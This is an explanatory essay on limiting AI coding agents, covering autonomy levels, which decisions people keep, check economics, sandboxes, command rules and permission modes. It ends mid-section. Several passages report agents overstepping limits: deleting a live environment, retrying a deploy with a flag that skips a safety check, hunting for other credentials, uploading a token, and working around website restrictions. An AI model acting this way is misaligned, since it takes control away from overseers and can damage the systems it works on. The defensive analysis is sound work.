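# AI coding agents in limited roles, with high-risk decisions kept by people

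## What coding agents do and what it means to limit them

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and work through a software task in many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Earlier coding assistants completed a line of code or answered a question and left the programmer to do the rest. An agent can take a request in ordinary English, search an existing program for the code the request affects, change a dozen files and run the program's tests to see whether anything broke.

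A coding agent in a limited role may draft or propose work, but a person must approve it before it can have certain effects. Teams differ on which effects require approval, but they usually include those where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as money leaving an account or new code reaching customers.

### The path of a change

Take a small team that runs an online shop and wants to offer refunds. The job has five pieces:

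- a refund rule, which settles who can have money back, how much, and until when
- a screen on which to ask for it
- a change to the database, so that the shop keeps a record of each refund next to the order it belongs to
- a link to the payment provider, the outside company that charges customers' cards and will have to send the money back
- a release, when all of this becomes available to real customers

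An agent could write a first version of nearly all of it. But the parts differ greatly in blast radius, which is the number of systems, people or records a mistake could affect. A crooked button on the refund screen annoys the people who see it, while a bug in the payment link could pay a thousand customers twice.

The work starts with a request, which an agent can help write. In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to rebuilding the software development lifecycle (SDLC) around agents, the person with the idea describes the problem, and the agent asks about scope, users and constraints, then writes a short statement for a product owner to correct. A good request also contains acceptance criteria, which are conditions that the finished work must meet and that a test or a person can check, such as "No refund exceeds what the customer paid."

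Next, the agent makes a plan. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how an agent does this when the request calls for a new component on a screen. The agent reads neighbouring files to find where the component belongs, searches for what those files depend on, and runs commands to trace how data moves between the screen and the server. It then drafts a plan listing which files to modify and how. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode, in which the agent may investigate and write a plan but may not change the code until a person accepts the plan. Any two of the request, the plan and the code can be inconsistent. The request describes what somebody wants, the plan describes how the agent intends to do it, and the code, as Felder and colleagues put it, "records what the agent actually changed".

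The agent then edits the files to produce a patch, a proposed set of changes to the code. Programmers read the patch as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The agent can also write tests, small programs that run part of the shop's code and compare the outcome with the right answer. When a test fails, the agent reads the error, changes the patch and runs the test again, possibly many times with nobody watching.

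A pull request submits the patch for checking and discussion before it joins the team's shared code. Opening one starts continuous integration, the automatic builds and tests that run on every proposed change. Colleagues read the diff and comment on it. For sensitive files, the team may have named a code owner, a person or group who must approve any change. Merging adds the patch to the shared code, and deploying puts merged code into service for real users. If something goes wrong, the team can revert, or undo, the merged change, but reverting the refund code does not bring back money it has already sent.

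With the right credentials, an agent can also do these later steps: open the pull request, review another agent's patch, merge it, start the deployment and watch the live system. In Anthropic's version of the path, agents monitor the running software, and when a measurement leaves its permitted range, an agent diagnoses the fault and writes a new request, which starts the path again. People accept the request, the design and the plan, but Anthropic would have them review only "regulated and critical code" and let layers of agents review the rest. Anthropic's playbook is good evidence of what the tools can do, but weaker evidence of how much a company should hand over to them, because Anthropic sells the agent it describes.

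### Drafting, acting and deciding

An agent can act at every point on the path, so a listener learns very little from "we use an agent for the refund work." It helps to separate three powers that people often treat as one.

Drafting is producing something that has no effect until somebody uses it, such as a plan, a test or a patch. Acting is doing something to a system or taking something out of it, such as by running a command, installing a package, altering a database or calling the payment provider. Deciding is accepting a result as good enough for the next step to go ahead, such as by approving a plan, merging a pull request or releasing the refund screen to customers.

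Drafting is hard to separate from acting because an agent usually has to act in order to draft well. For example, it has to run a refund test to know that the test works. If the test calls the payment provider's real service instead of its test version, real money moves, even though the finished patch looks flawless. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The answers are self-reported, and the sample, recruited through LinkedIn and Prolific, does not represent developers in general.

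A team can also hand over a decision without meaning to. Suppose it lets continuous integration merge any patch whose tests pass, and the agent writes both the patch and the tests. Nobody has given the agent permission to merge, but in effect it accepts its own work, because it wrote the tests that the work has to pass. Similarly, if every merge starts a deployment, the person who approves a pull request also decides on the release, perhaps without realizing it.

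A limited role lets an agent draft freely, act within bounds, and decide rarely. A bad draft mostly wastes the time it takes to read and discard, so there is little reason to ration drafts, though an agent can produce a great deal and reading it all takes time. Teams can bound an agent's actions in several ways. A sandbox is a technical boundary on the files, networks and commands the agent can reach. Permission prompts ask a person to approve one specific action before the agent takes it. In automatic action review, a second model approves or blocks actions in that person's place. A team might also sensibly let an agent make a minor decision, such as merging a corrected spelling on a help page, but it would be odd to let the same agent settle how long customers have to claim a refund.

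### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most convenient scale for describing such arrangements. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
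|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or makes a suggestion and waits | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the user | Edits the agent's work and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps with no way to take over |
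| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it hits a blocker or a consequential action | Approves, rejects, supplies a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the logs and switches the agent off |

To show that autonomy is a design choice and not a by-product of ability, Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five levels of autonomy. The model, the tools and the request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, stay the same. At level 2, the user edits the agent's draft plan and does the data analysis themselves. At level 4, the agent shows its plan for information only and comes back to the user when it needs a login. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. A team can therefore keep an agent at a low level even when the model is very strong, for example because the refund system handles money.

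The five-level scale measures autonomy, which Feng and colleagues explicitly separate from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with free access to a company's systems that stops to ask before each step has high agency and low autonomy. Because the levels describe only how much the agent involves its user, one has to look at the bounds on its actions to judge how much damage it could do in between.

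Grading automation by level long predates language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined it by distinguishing four kinds of function a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A system can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For a coding agent, reading the codebase is acquisition, working out why a test fails is analysis, choosing between two designs is selection, and running a database change is implementation.

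That model suggests that a limited role has no single level, but is high in some functions and low in others. The ten-point scale is also finer than Feng's on human approval, where the distinction matters most. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that applies the scale to farm robots, describes level 4 as a machine that proposes an option the human is free to reject, and level 6 as a machine that gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. A company's policy could describe either as "a person approves." But at level 6 silence counts as consent, so a release that goes out at five o'clock unless somebody objects does not meet the definition of a limited role, which requires a person's acceptance.

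The drafting jobs fall at different levels on Feng's scale. Drafting a plan belongs at level 2 or 3. The agent writes the first version, and the developer edits it directly or asks the agent to revise it. Tests sit around level 3, because the agent can write and run them mostly on its own but has to ask someone what the right answer is. It can't tell from the code alone, for example, whether the shop means to refund postage. A patch can go to level 4, where the agent keeps editing files within its bounds once a person has accepted the plan, and stops for blockers and consequential actions, most obviously the merge. For merging and deploying anything that touches refunds, the team would hold the agent to level 1, where it may prepare or suggest the step and a person carries it out.

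Few developers seem to vary autonomy in this way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, reported autonomy differed much more between developers than between activities, which looks more like personal habit than a choice made for each step. The scale may also be awkward to apply. Wu and colleagues first included Feng's five roles in their questionnaire, but dropped them after pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret.

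Level 4 deserves some extra suspicion, because an approver who approves everything is in effect only an observer, as at level 5. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and they note that if a level 4 agent needs only one easy approval to produce some outcome, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Use of AI agents has grown quickly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its 2025 survey that 31% of respondents used agents at work. By late April 2026 the figure was 59%, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Both polls asked about agents in any kind of work, not only coding. More than 49,000 people took the 2025 survey, reported in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), but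 only 1,100 answered the April follow-up. The full 2026 survey drew over 30,000 people. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of those who already use AI use coding agents, which is not comparable with the earlier figures for all respondents. Respondents to the annual surveys are also volunteers, whom Stack Overflow reaches mostly through its own site and mailing list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Sampling seems unlikely to explain a 28-point increase, so the rise is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

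At the leading AI companies, agents now write most of the code. In its playbook, Anthropic assumes that everyone else will reach this point too, and argues that people cannot keep up by reading each line themselves "once agents write most of the diff".

Most developers already keep their agents in something like a limited role, though informally. In the April poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. In the larger autumn survey, developers used AI mainly to write code in areas they knew (67%) and to debug (61%); only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Some 48% told Stack Overflow (2026) that they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, another 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and only 7% trusted it for important decisions as well.

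## Deciding which decisions people keep

People who have to approve everything an agent does have little attention left for the approvals that matter. Amazon Web Services therefore sorts agents' actions into three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions by itself and medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed. Only high-risk or irreversible actions have to wait for a person's explicit approval.

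AWS sorts by impact and reversibility, which are sensible places to start but leave something out. The shop could change its refund period from 30 days to 14 with one edit, and back again the next day, yet the owner would be astonished to learn that an agent had picked the number. Five tests catch more of the decisions that people should keep:

- Can the team undo it?
- How large is the blast radius?
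- Would somebody notice an error in time?
- Does it turn on knowledge or values that are absent from the code?
- Must a particular person answer for it?

Undoing a decision means undoing its effects as well as the code. A team with a tested backup can restore a deleted database table in an hour, but if the backup is untested, the team can't be sure it will work. An email to ten thousand customers can't be unsent. Vague requests add to the risk, because an agent may interpret them as calling for an irreversible action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel copies of the code that people work on separately. The agent went to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

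Agents can misjudge blast radius too. Anthropic describes "honest mistakes" in which an agent assumes a shared resource is only for testing, or wrongly assumes a branch is its own. So the team should estimate the blast radius itself before the work starts rather than rely on the agent's description of what a change will touch.

Whether somebody notices an error in time depends on how quickly the harm builds up. If the checkout page crashes, orders stop and the team knows within minutes. A bug that refunds postage to people who aren't entitled to it produces no error message, and customers rarely complain about being refunded too much. If the bug costs $200 a day and the accountant finds it at the end of the month, the shop has lost about $6,000, quite possibly more than it would have lost in an hour without a checkout.

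Some decisions also depend on things the code leaves out. Some of these are facts, such as a promise the owner once made to a wholesale customer. The team can write facts down for the agent, but they go out of date, and an agent can also invent false ones. Fortune (2026) reports that agents which reason for too long without checking the real system form assumptions about its state that drift from reality, and then issue commands based on those assumptions. The rest are questions of values, such as how generous the shop wants to be to somebody who returns a parcel on day 31. A stronger model doesn't help much with these, because there is no answer until somebody chooses one.

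Finally, some decisions need a person who can explain them afterwards and put things right. A customer, a bank or a regulator may ask why the shop refused a refund, and none of them will accept "the agent decided" for long. AWS advises teams to log each oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reasons and the time. The log is worth having only if the reviewer had enough time and knowledge to say no, because otherwise it only identifies someone to blame.

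How much one test matters can depend on the others, so they don't add up to a score. A large blast radius matters little by itself. For example, correcting a spelling mistake on the home page affects every visitor but does no harm. Blast radius matters a great deal when the change is also hard to undo or its errors are hard to see. But a clear dependence on values can be enough to keep a decision with a person, as with the refund period.

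### The refund decisions

For the online shop, the tests come out roughly like this.

| Decision | Can the team undo it? | Blast radius | Would somebody notice in time? | What is absent from the code | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the refund message | Yes, with an edit | Customers who ask for refunds | Probably, on a quick read | The shop's tone, and what it is willing to promise | The agent, except for promises |
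| Refund rule | Only for future orders | Every order | Slowly, if the rule is merely too generous | Nearly everything | The owner |
| Database change | Only with a working backup | Possibly every order record | Not if it damages old records quietly | Which reports and people rely on the old records | A developer |
| Payment credentials | The shop can cancel a key but may not recover the money | Everything the key can reach | Perhaps only on the bank statement | Whom the shop trusts with its money | The owner |
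| Release | The team can stop new refunds but not recall old ones | Every customer | Only if somebody is watching | Whether this is a good week for it | A named developer |

Several of these decisions can be split further. "Your refund is on its way" is harmless, but "You will have your money within 24 hours" is a promise that the shop may have to keep even if the payment provider takes five days. The team could let the agent choose the tone but have a person approve any sentence that contains a date, an amount or a commitment.

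The database change also involves two decisions. Adding a new, empty table for refunds is fairly safe because nothing depends on it yet, but altering the existing orders table is much riskier because the rest of the shop reads from it. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case where an agent, without the user intending it, attempted a migration (a scripted change to a database's structure) on a production database, meaning one in live use.

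Payment credentials are the keys that let software move the shop's money. They differ from the other rows because handing them over also hands over many later decisions. An agent with the live key can issue any refund the key permits, even one that breaks the owner's rule. The agent can do its drafting with a test key, which moves no real money, so the shop loses little by keeping the live key to itself.

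An agent can help even with the refund rule, the row that seems to leave it the least to do. The owner decides the refund period, how to handle postage and whether sale items count. The agent can list cases the owner forgot, such as a gift whose recipient wants the money or an order paid for partly with a voucher.

Sending everything important to the most experienced person is a simpler test, but it would overload a small team. In the Wharton commentary *Governing AI Agents*, Jon Iwry recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect business-critical factors such as revenue, compliance and customer experience. At a shop, that covers almost everything, arguably including the wording of the refund message. A bank might have enough senior developers to review all of it, but a team of four would soon exhaust its only one.

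### When a check pays for itself

The tests show which decisions need a person's attention, but that attention costs money, so in borderline cases it helps to calculate whether a check is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of the agent's work contains a serious error, *q* the share of such errors that a checker catches, *L* the loss if an error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check.

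Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the team pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss whenever there is an error that the checker misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. The check is the cheaper option when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

As an invented example, let *p* = 2%, *q* = 70% and *c* = $60, perhaps 45 minutes of a developer's time. The check then saves 2% × 70% = 1.4% of *L* on average, so it breaks even when *L* is $60 ÷ 0.014, or about $4,300. Checking for a crooked button that costs the shop $50 in lost goodwill would save an average of 70 cents. A bug that sends a second $40 refund to a thousand customers costs $40,000, so checking for it would save an average of $560, more than nine times the cost of the check.

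The break-even figure depends heavily on how good the check is. Still with invented figures, and *p* at 2% throughout:

| Kind of check | Share of errors caught | Cost | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 70% | $60 | $4,300 |
| The same time spent by a tired reviewer | 35% | $60 | $8,600 |
| The same time, with hardly any attention | 10% | $60 | $30,000 |
| A quick skim | 20% | $5 | $1,250 |

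If a check catches half as many errors, the potential loss must be twice as large before the check is worth its cost. If it catches only 10% of errors, the shop would waste money by checking anything that could cost it less than $30,000. The shop would also believe that a person had looked at the work, which may be a worse problem than the wasted money.

The skim does surprisingly well because it is cheap. Moving from a skim to a careful reading costs another $55 and catches another 50% of the errors, which is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $5,500. With these numbers, the shop would check nothing when the possible loss is below $1,250, skim between $1,250 and $5,500, and read carefully above that. A skim is fine as long as everybody knows it was a skim. If the reviewer records it as "approved", the next person may reasonably skip a check they would otherwise have made.

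The term *c* should also include the delays and extra work that a check causes, as well as reading time, or it will be too low. A patch that waits two days for a reviewer holds up whatever depends on it, and a reviewer who wrongly rejects good work creates more work.

The formula has three weaknesses that matter more than the choice of figures. The most common is that the team rarely knows *p*. If the true figure is 0.2%, the careful check breaks even at about $43,000, and if it is 5%, at about $1,700. Experience narrows this range slowly. A record of 50 patches without a serious error is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of nearly 6%, and ruling out 2% would take about 150 clean patches. Those patches also need to resemble the next one, so a record built on refund screens is not much of a guide to payment links. Large companies can use automatic risk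 scores based on many past changes, but a small shop has to guess, and it should probably guess high for anything new.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a shop makes 100 small changes, each with a 2% chance of an error that costs $1,000. If the errors are independent, the shop should expect about two of them, for a loss of $2,000. But if all 100 changes rely on the same belief about whether the payment provider counts in dollars or cents, and that belief has a 2% chance of being wrong, the shop has a 2% chance of losing $100,000 at once. The expected loss is still $2,000. Review is also less effective against shared errors. A reviewer who learned the provider's rules from the same mistaken document as the agent will catch almost none of them, however carefully they read, so *q* falls close to zero in the cases where review matters most.

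Irreversible harm causes a different problem, because the average loss is a poor guide for an owner who has only one shop to lose. Say an agent holds the shop's live payment key and takes 1,000 actions a year with it, each with a one in 100,000 chance of an error that costs $5 million and bankrupts the business. The formula values a check on each action at $35, which is less than the $60 it costs. But skipping the checks leaves the shop with about a 1% chance of bankruptcy every year. A large bank might accept many risks of that size because it can absorb the average loss. The shop's owner should probably refuse the risk, and the cheapest way to do that is to keep the key from the agent, which also removes the need for the 1,000 checks. Some losses also fall on people who never agreed to the risk, such as customers whose home addresses leak, and it isn't obvious that any value of *L* makes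 that acceptable.

So the formula is useful for deciding how much effort to spend on ordinary, recoverable mistakes. For the live payment key or the only copy of the order records, the five tests should be enough to decide without the formula.

### Why drafting stays valuable

An agent that can't safely finish a job can still be useful on it, because the labour and the risk in software mostly fall at different points. Most of the hours go into writing code and tests, while most of the danger lies in the few moments when a change takes effect. A draft has little effect until a person accepts it, so a team can delegate a large part of the labour with much less of the risk.

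Suppose, again with invented figures, that the refund work takes 40 hours by hand, of which 32 go into writing code and eight into deciding, checking and releasing. With an agent writing the code, those eight hours might grow to 14, because people now have to explain what they want and read code they didn't write. The team still saves 26 hours at little risk. Full autonomy would save the remaining 14 too, but at much greater risk, because those are the hours in which somebody might notice that the payment link pays people twice.

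The argument also holds for a strong agent. Better drafts increase the savings and *p* may fall, but the release is no easier to undo.

One objection is that explaining a job to an agent and checking its work can take longer than doing the job by hand. Sometimes this is true. A developer who knows the payment code well might fix a rounding error in ten minutes, but need five minutes to explain the problem to an agent and another ten to check its fix properly. Let *d* be the time needed to do the job by hand, *g* the time spent getting a draft, *r* the time spent checking it, and *s* the share of drafts so bad that the developer has to do the job by hand anyway. Using the agent saves time on average when *g* + *r* is less than (1 − *s*) × *d*. For a four-hour job with 15 minutes of explaining, an hour of checking and a quarter of the drafts thrown away, *g* + *r* is 1.25 hours and (1 − *s*)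 × *d* is three hours, so the agent is well worth using. For the rounding error, using the agent takes longer even if no draft is ever thrown away.

The objection is strongest for small, subtle changes by somebody who already knows the answer, and weaker for work that is tedious to produce but easy to check, like a screen with twelve form fields. Its comparison also tends to be wrong, because on most teams a colleague would review handwritten code too, so much of *r* is work the team was already doing. The team's main loss is the author's understanding of the code, which used to come from writing it. The reviewer now has to build that understanding from scratch.

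The other, more fundamental objection is that "little effect until accepted" assumes acceptance is a real decision, when the draft itself influences the person deciding. An owner who has never thought about refunds and receives a tidy page proposing 30 days, no postage and a 10% restocking fee will probably start from those numbers, and may never ask where the restocking fee came from.

This can't be fixed completely, but the team can make it less likely. For decisions that people keep, the person can write down their own answer before seeing the agent's. The owner might write a single line, "30 days, full price, we pay postage if it was our fault", and the agent can then look for gaps in it. Iwry's Wharton commentary also suggests requiring agents to cite up-to-date sources, so that readers can check those and not rely only on how confident the text sounds.

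### Wrong advice at Amazon

The best-known example of harm from advice alone comes from Amazon, though almost every detail is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" because its systems had allowed an engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", so the bad advice may well have caused a different, smaller incident.

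It is strange to call the incident "unrelated to AI" when an engineer acted on an AI tool's wrong answer. Amazon still has a point, because a person who read the same old page without AI could have made the same mistake, and better safeguards would have contained it either way. The case is awkward for anyone who wants to keep agents in a limited role. By Amazon's account, the tool only gave advice and a person chose to follow it, as is supposed to happen in a limited role, but customers were still affected.

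Amazon's response is also disputed. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. According to the Financial Times, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that someone removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document for the meeting before it took place, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and the Wharton commentary both treat the sign-off rule as fact. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

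Temporary controls on critical systems may partly explain the discrepancy between the Financial Times's account and Amazon's denial. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes, based on internal documents, a temporary tightening for roughly 335 critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. NDTV reports that Treadwell used the phrase "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. A rule that applied to every change to critical systems, AI-assisted or not, would be consistent with Amazon's denial, but the sign-off rule the Financial Times described would not. The public reports don't establish whether Amazon dropped that sign-off rule, narrowed it or never adopted it, so it isn't an established precedent.

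A rule based on the system also seems better than a rule based on whether AI helped. If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, extra review for AI-written code would have missed it, because there was none to review. The engineer might not have thought of the change as AI-assisted. The five tests have the same advantage. They concern what a decision can do, so they apply equally to a patch from an agent, a command from an engineer and a suggestion read on a wiki.

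### Agents that act on their own choices

The Financial Times reported that in an earlier case, in mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which software runs. A cost calculator that AWS customers use was down for 13 hours. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

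Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is the set of permissions under which a person or tool works. The Stack quotes Amazon's explanation that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also denies the report that a second event affected AWS.

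Both accounts of the December event could be true, with the permissions allowing the tool to delete the environment and the tool choosing to do it. Amazon's reply doesn't mention the deletion. By the tests, deleting a live environment was a decision for a person, but the misconfigured role unintentionally gave it to the agent. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, is consistent with that. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

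On either account, Kiro stayed within its permissions. But agents sometimes try to get around limits. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a command to deploy software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic attributes this behavior to overeagerness, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve.

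Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real outside websites. In some cases, the models worked around a restriction to reach data or to get past the limits of their own tools. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The company considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed over the summer, in which models attacked real systems during security exercises. It thinks the behaviour in those exercises is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

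Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but these admissions are against its interest, so they are easier to believe than its reassurances. The shop can't get a value for *p* from a collection of incidents, because they don't show how often its own agent would do something similar. They do show that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. If the shop tells the agent not to release without approval but the agent has the credentials to deploy, people keep the release decision only as long as the agent follows that instruction.

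## Limiting what the agent can do without asking

If the online shop doesn't want its agent to deploy the refund code, it could withhold the password for the live server, run the agent in a sandbox that can't reach that server, forbid the deployment command, or require the agent to ask before deploying. Without the password, the agent can't log in, whatever command it writes and even if its supervisor is too tired to notice. A permission request helps only if someone reads it. So it makes sense to settle credentials first, then the sandbox, then the command rules, and to use permission requests only for what those limits don't cover.

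Two real configurations are useful guides. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the settings under which its staff use Codex. Anthropic documents Claude Code's settings but changes them often, so the defaults described here are from late November 2026.

### Credentials the agent never receives

An agent running on a developer's laptop can usually read whatever the developer can read, including passwords, keys and access tokens left over from earlier jobs. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Excess access is often accidental, as Amazon says it was with Kiro's permissions.

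The cleanest solution is to remove credentials before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex does this for tasks that run on OpenAI's servers. During a setup phase, Codex can use the network and secrets to install the packages the project needs. It then deletes the secrets before the agent starts work. On a laptop, the credentials stay on the disk, but users can make particular files unreadable to the agent and still let it edit others.

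OpenAI's internal settings keep the logins for Codex and its connected tools in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for passwords. They also require staff to sign in through the company's workspace, where the company can log what the agent does. The settings don't remove other passwords from the machine.

When automatic action review is on, Claude Code by default lets the agent read a project's .env file, where developers commonly keep keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to. This is sensible, because an agent can't test a payment link without a test key. But if the live payment key is in the same file, the review could let a real refund through, because it looks just like the permitted use. Blocking the provider's web address might not help, since some providers use the same address for test and live payments and tell them apart only by the key. The shop should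 put the test key in the file and keep the live key somewhere the agent's account can't read.

An agent without credentials for the live shop can't find out why a refund failed there. Read-only access is a reasonable compromise for error logs but a worse one for order records, because the agent can still copy a customer's address into a pull request. A database of invented orders is usually good enough for drafting code.

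### A sandbox around files and network

A sandbox guards against damage an agent could do without any special credential, such as overwriting a developer's other projects. It has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send private files elsewhere, and one with unrestricted file access could undo the network restrictions.

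On a laptop, Codex's default sandbox lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks its commands from using the network. Within that folder, the project's recorded history and Codex's own settings stay read-only, so the agent can't loosen its limits by editing a file. The operating system enforces these limits, which makes them much stronger than instructions to the agent.

OpenAI's staff can choose a sandbox where Codex can only read files or one where it can also write to approved folders, but they can't switch the sandbox off. The company's network list lets Codex reach expected addresses, blocks some others, such as pastebin.com (a public site for sharing text), and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return OpenAI's stored copies of pages rather than live ones. Administrators set these requirements centrally, and users can't override them.

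In Claude Code, the permission settings determine whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox, which is chosen separately, determines what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares options ranging from a light sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The shop could reasonably start with the light sandbox, but an agent that runs unattended overnight should run in a virtual machine.

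An agent in a sandbox can still make mistakes there, such as writing a refund rule that issues every refund twice or deleting half the project. The team can restore deleted code from the project's history only if it has saved the code there, so nobody should keep the only copy of anything in a folder where an agent can write.

A sandbox that is too tight can also lead users to abandon it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes users who grew frustrated with constant requests at the sandbox boundary and switched to Full Access, a mode with no sandbox. If the agent asks ten times a day to write to the same scratch folder, it is better to add that folder to the sandbox.

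### Rules for commands

Command rules allow a command, forbid it or require approval for it, depending on how the command begins. OpenAI's published examples let Codex use read-only commands to view and list pull requests and inspect running services without asking. Other rules can block a dangerous command or make the agent wait for approval.

Claude Code has the same three kinds of rule, called allow, ask and deny. A deny rule applies in every permission mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. It is also more durable than an instruction given in conversation, because it is stored in a settings file. If a user tells Claude "don't push", automatic action review will block attempts to push code to the shared server, but it rereads that instruction from the conversation each time. The instruction can be lost when a long conversation is condensed to save space.

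Rules fail most often because people write them too broadly. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files, call a payment provider or start other programs. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's users had this rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules with the same effect. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules, such as one that allows only the command that runs the project's tests.

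A precise rule is still weaker than withholding a credential, because the rule matches a command as written, and there is often another way to write it. Where possible, the team should also enforce the same limit on the server. By default, Claude Code's automatic review lets the agent push to any branch of the project, including the main one, unless the content breaks another rule. If the shop deploys whatever reaches the main branch, a routine push could release the refund screen. Branch protection, a setting on the code-hosting service that refuses unapproved changes to chosen branches, would stop that push however the agent wrote the command.

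### Permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six ways to handle an action that no rule settles and no sandbox blocks.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking a person | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands in the project | Code that somebody is reading as it changes |
| Plan | Reads and explores, but edits nothing until a person accepts a plan | Exploring before a change |
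| Auto | Reads, edits the project, and does whatever else automatic review approves | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reads, and does what the team has approved in advance; refuses the rest | Unattended scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review | Isolated machines only |

Claude Code used to start in manual mode. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and small-team plans, and by late November it was the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. A team that installs Claude Code today and changes nothing will see very few prompts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often people used the prompts to stop a harmful action.

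### Why prompts catch so little

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Finding out whether users read the prompts requires secretly inserting a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

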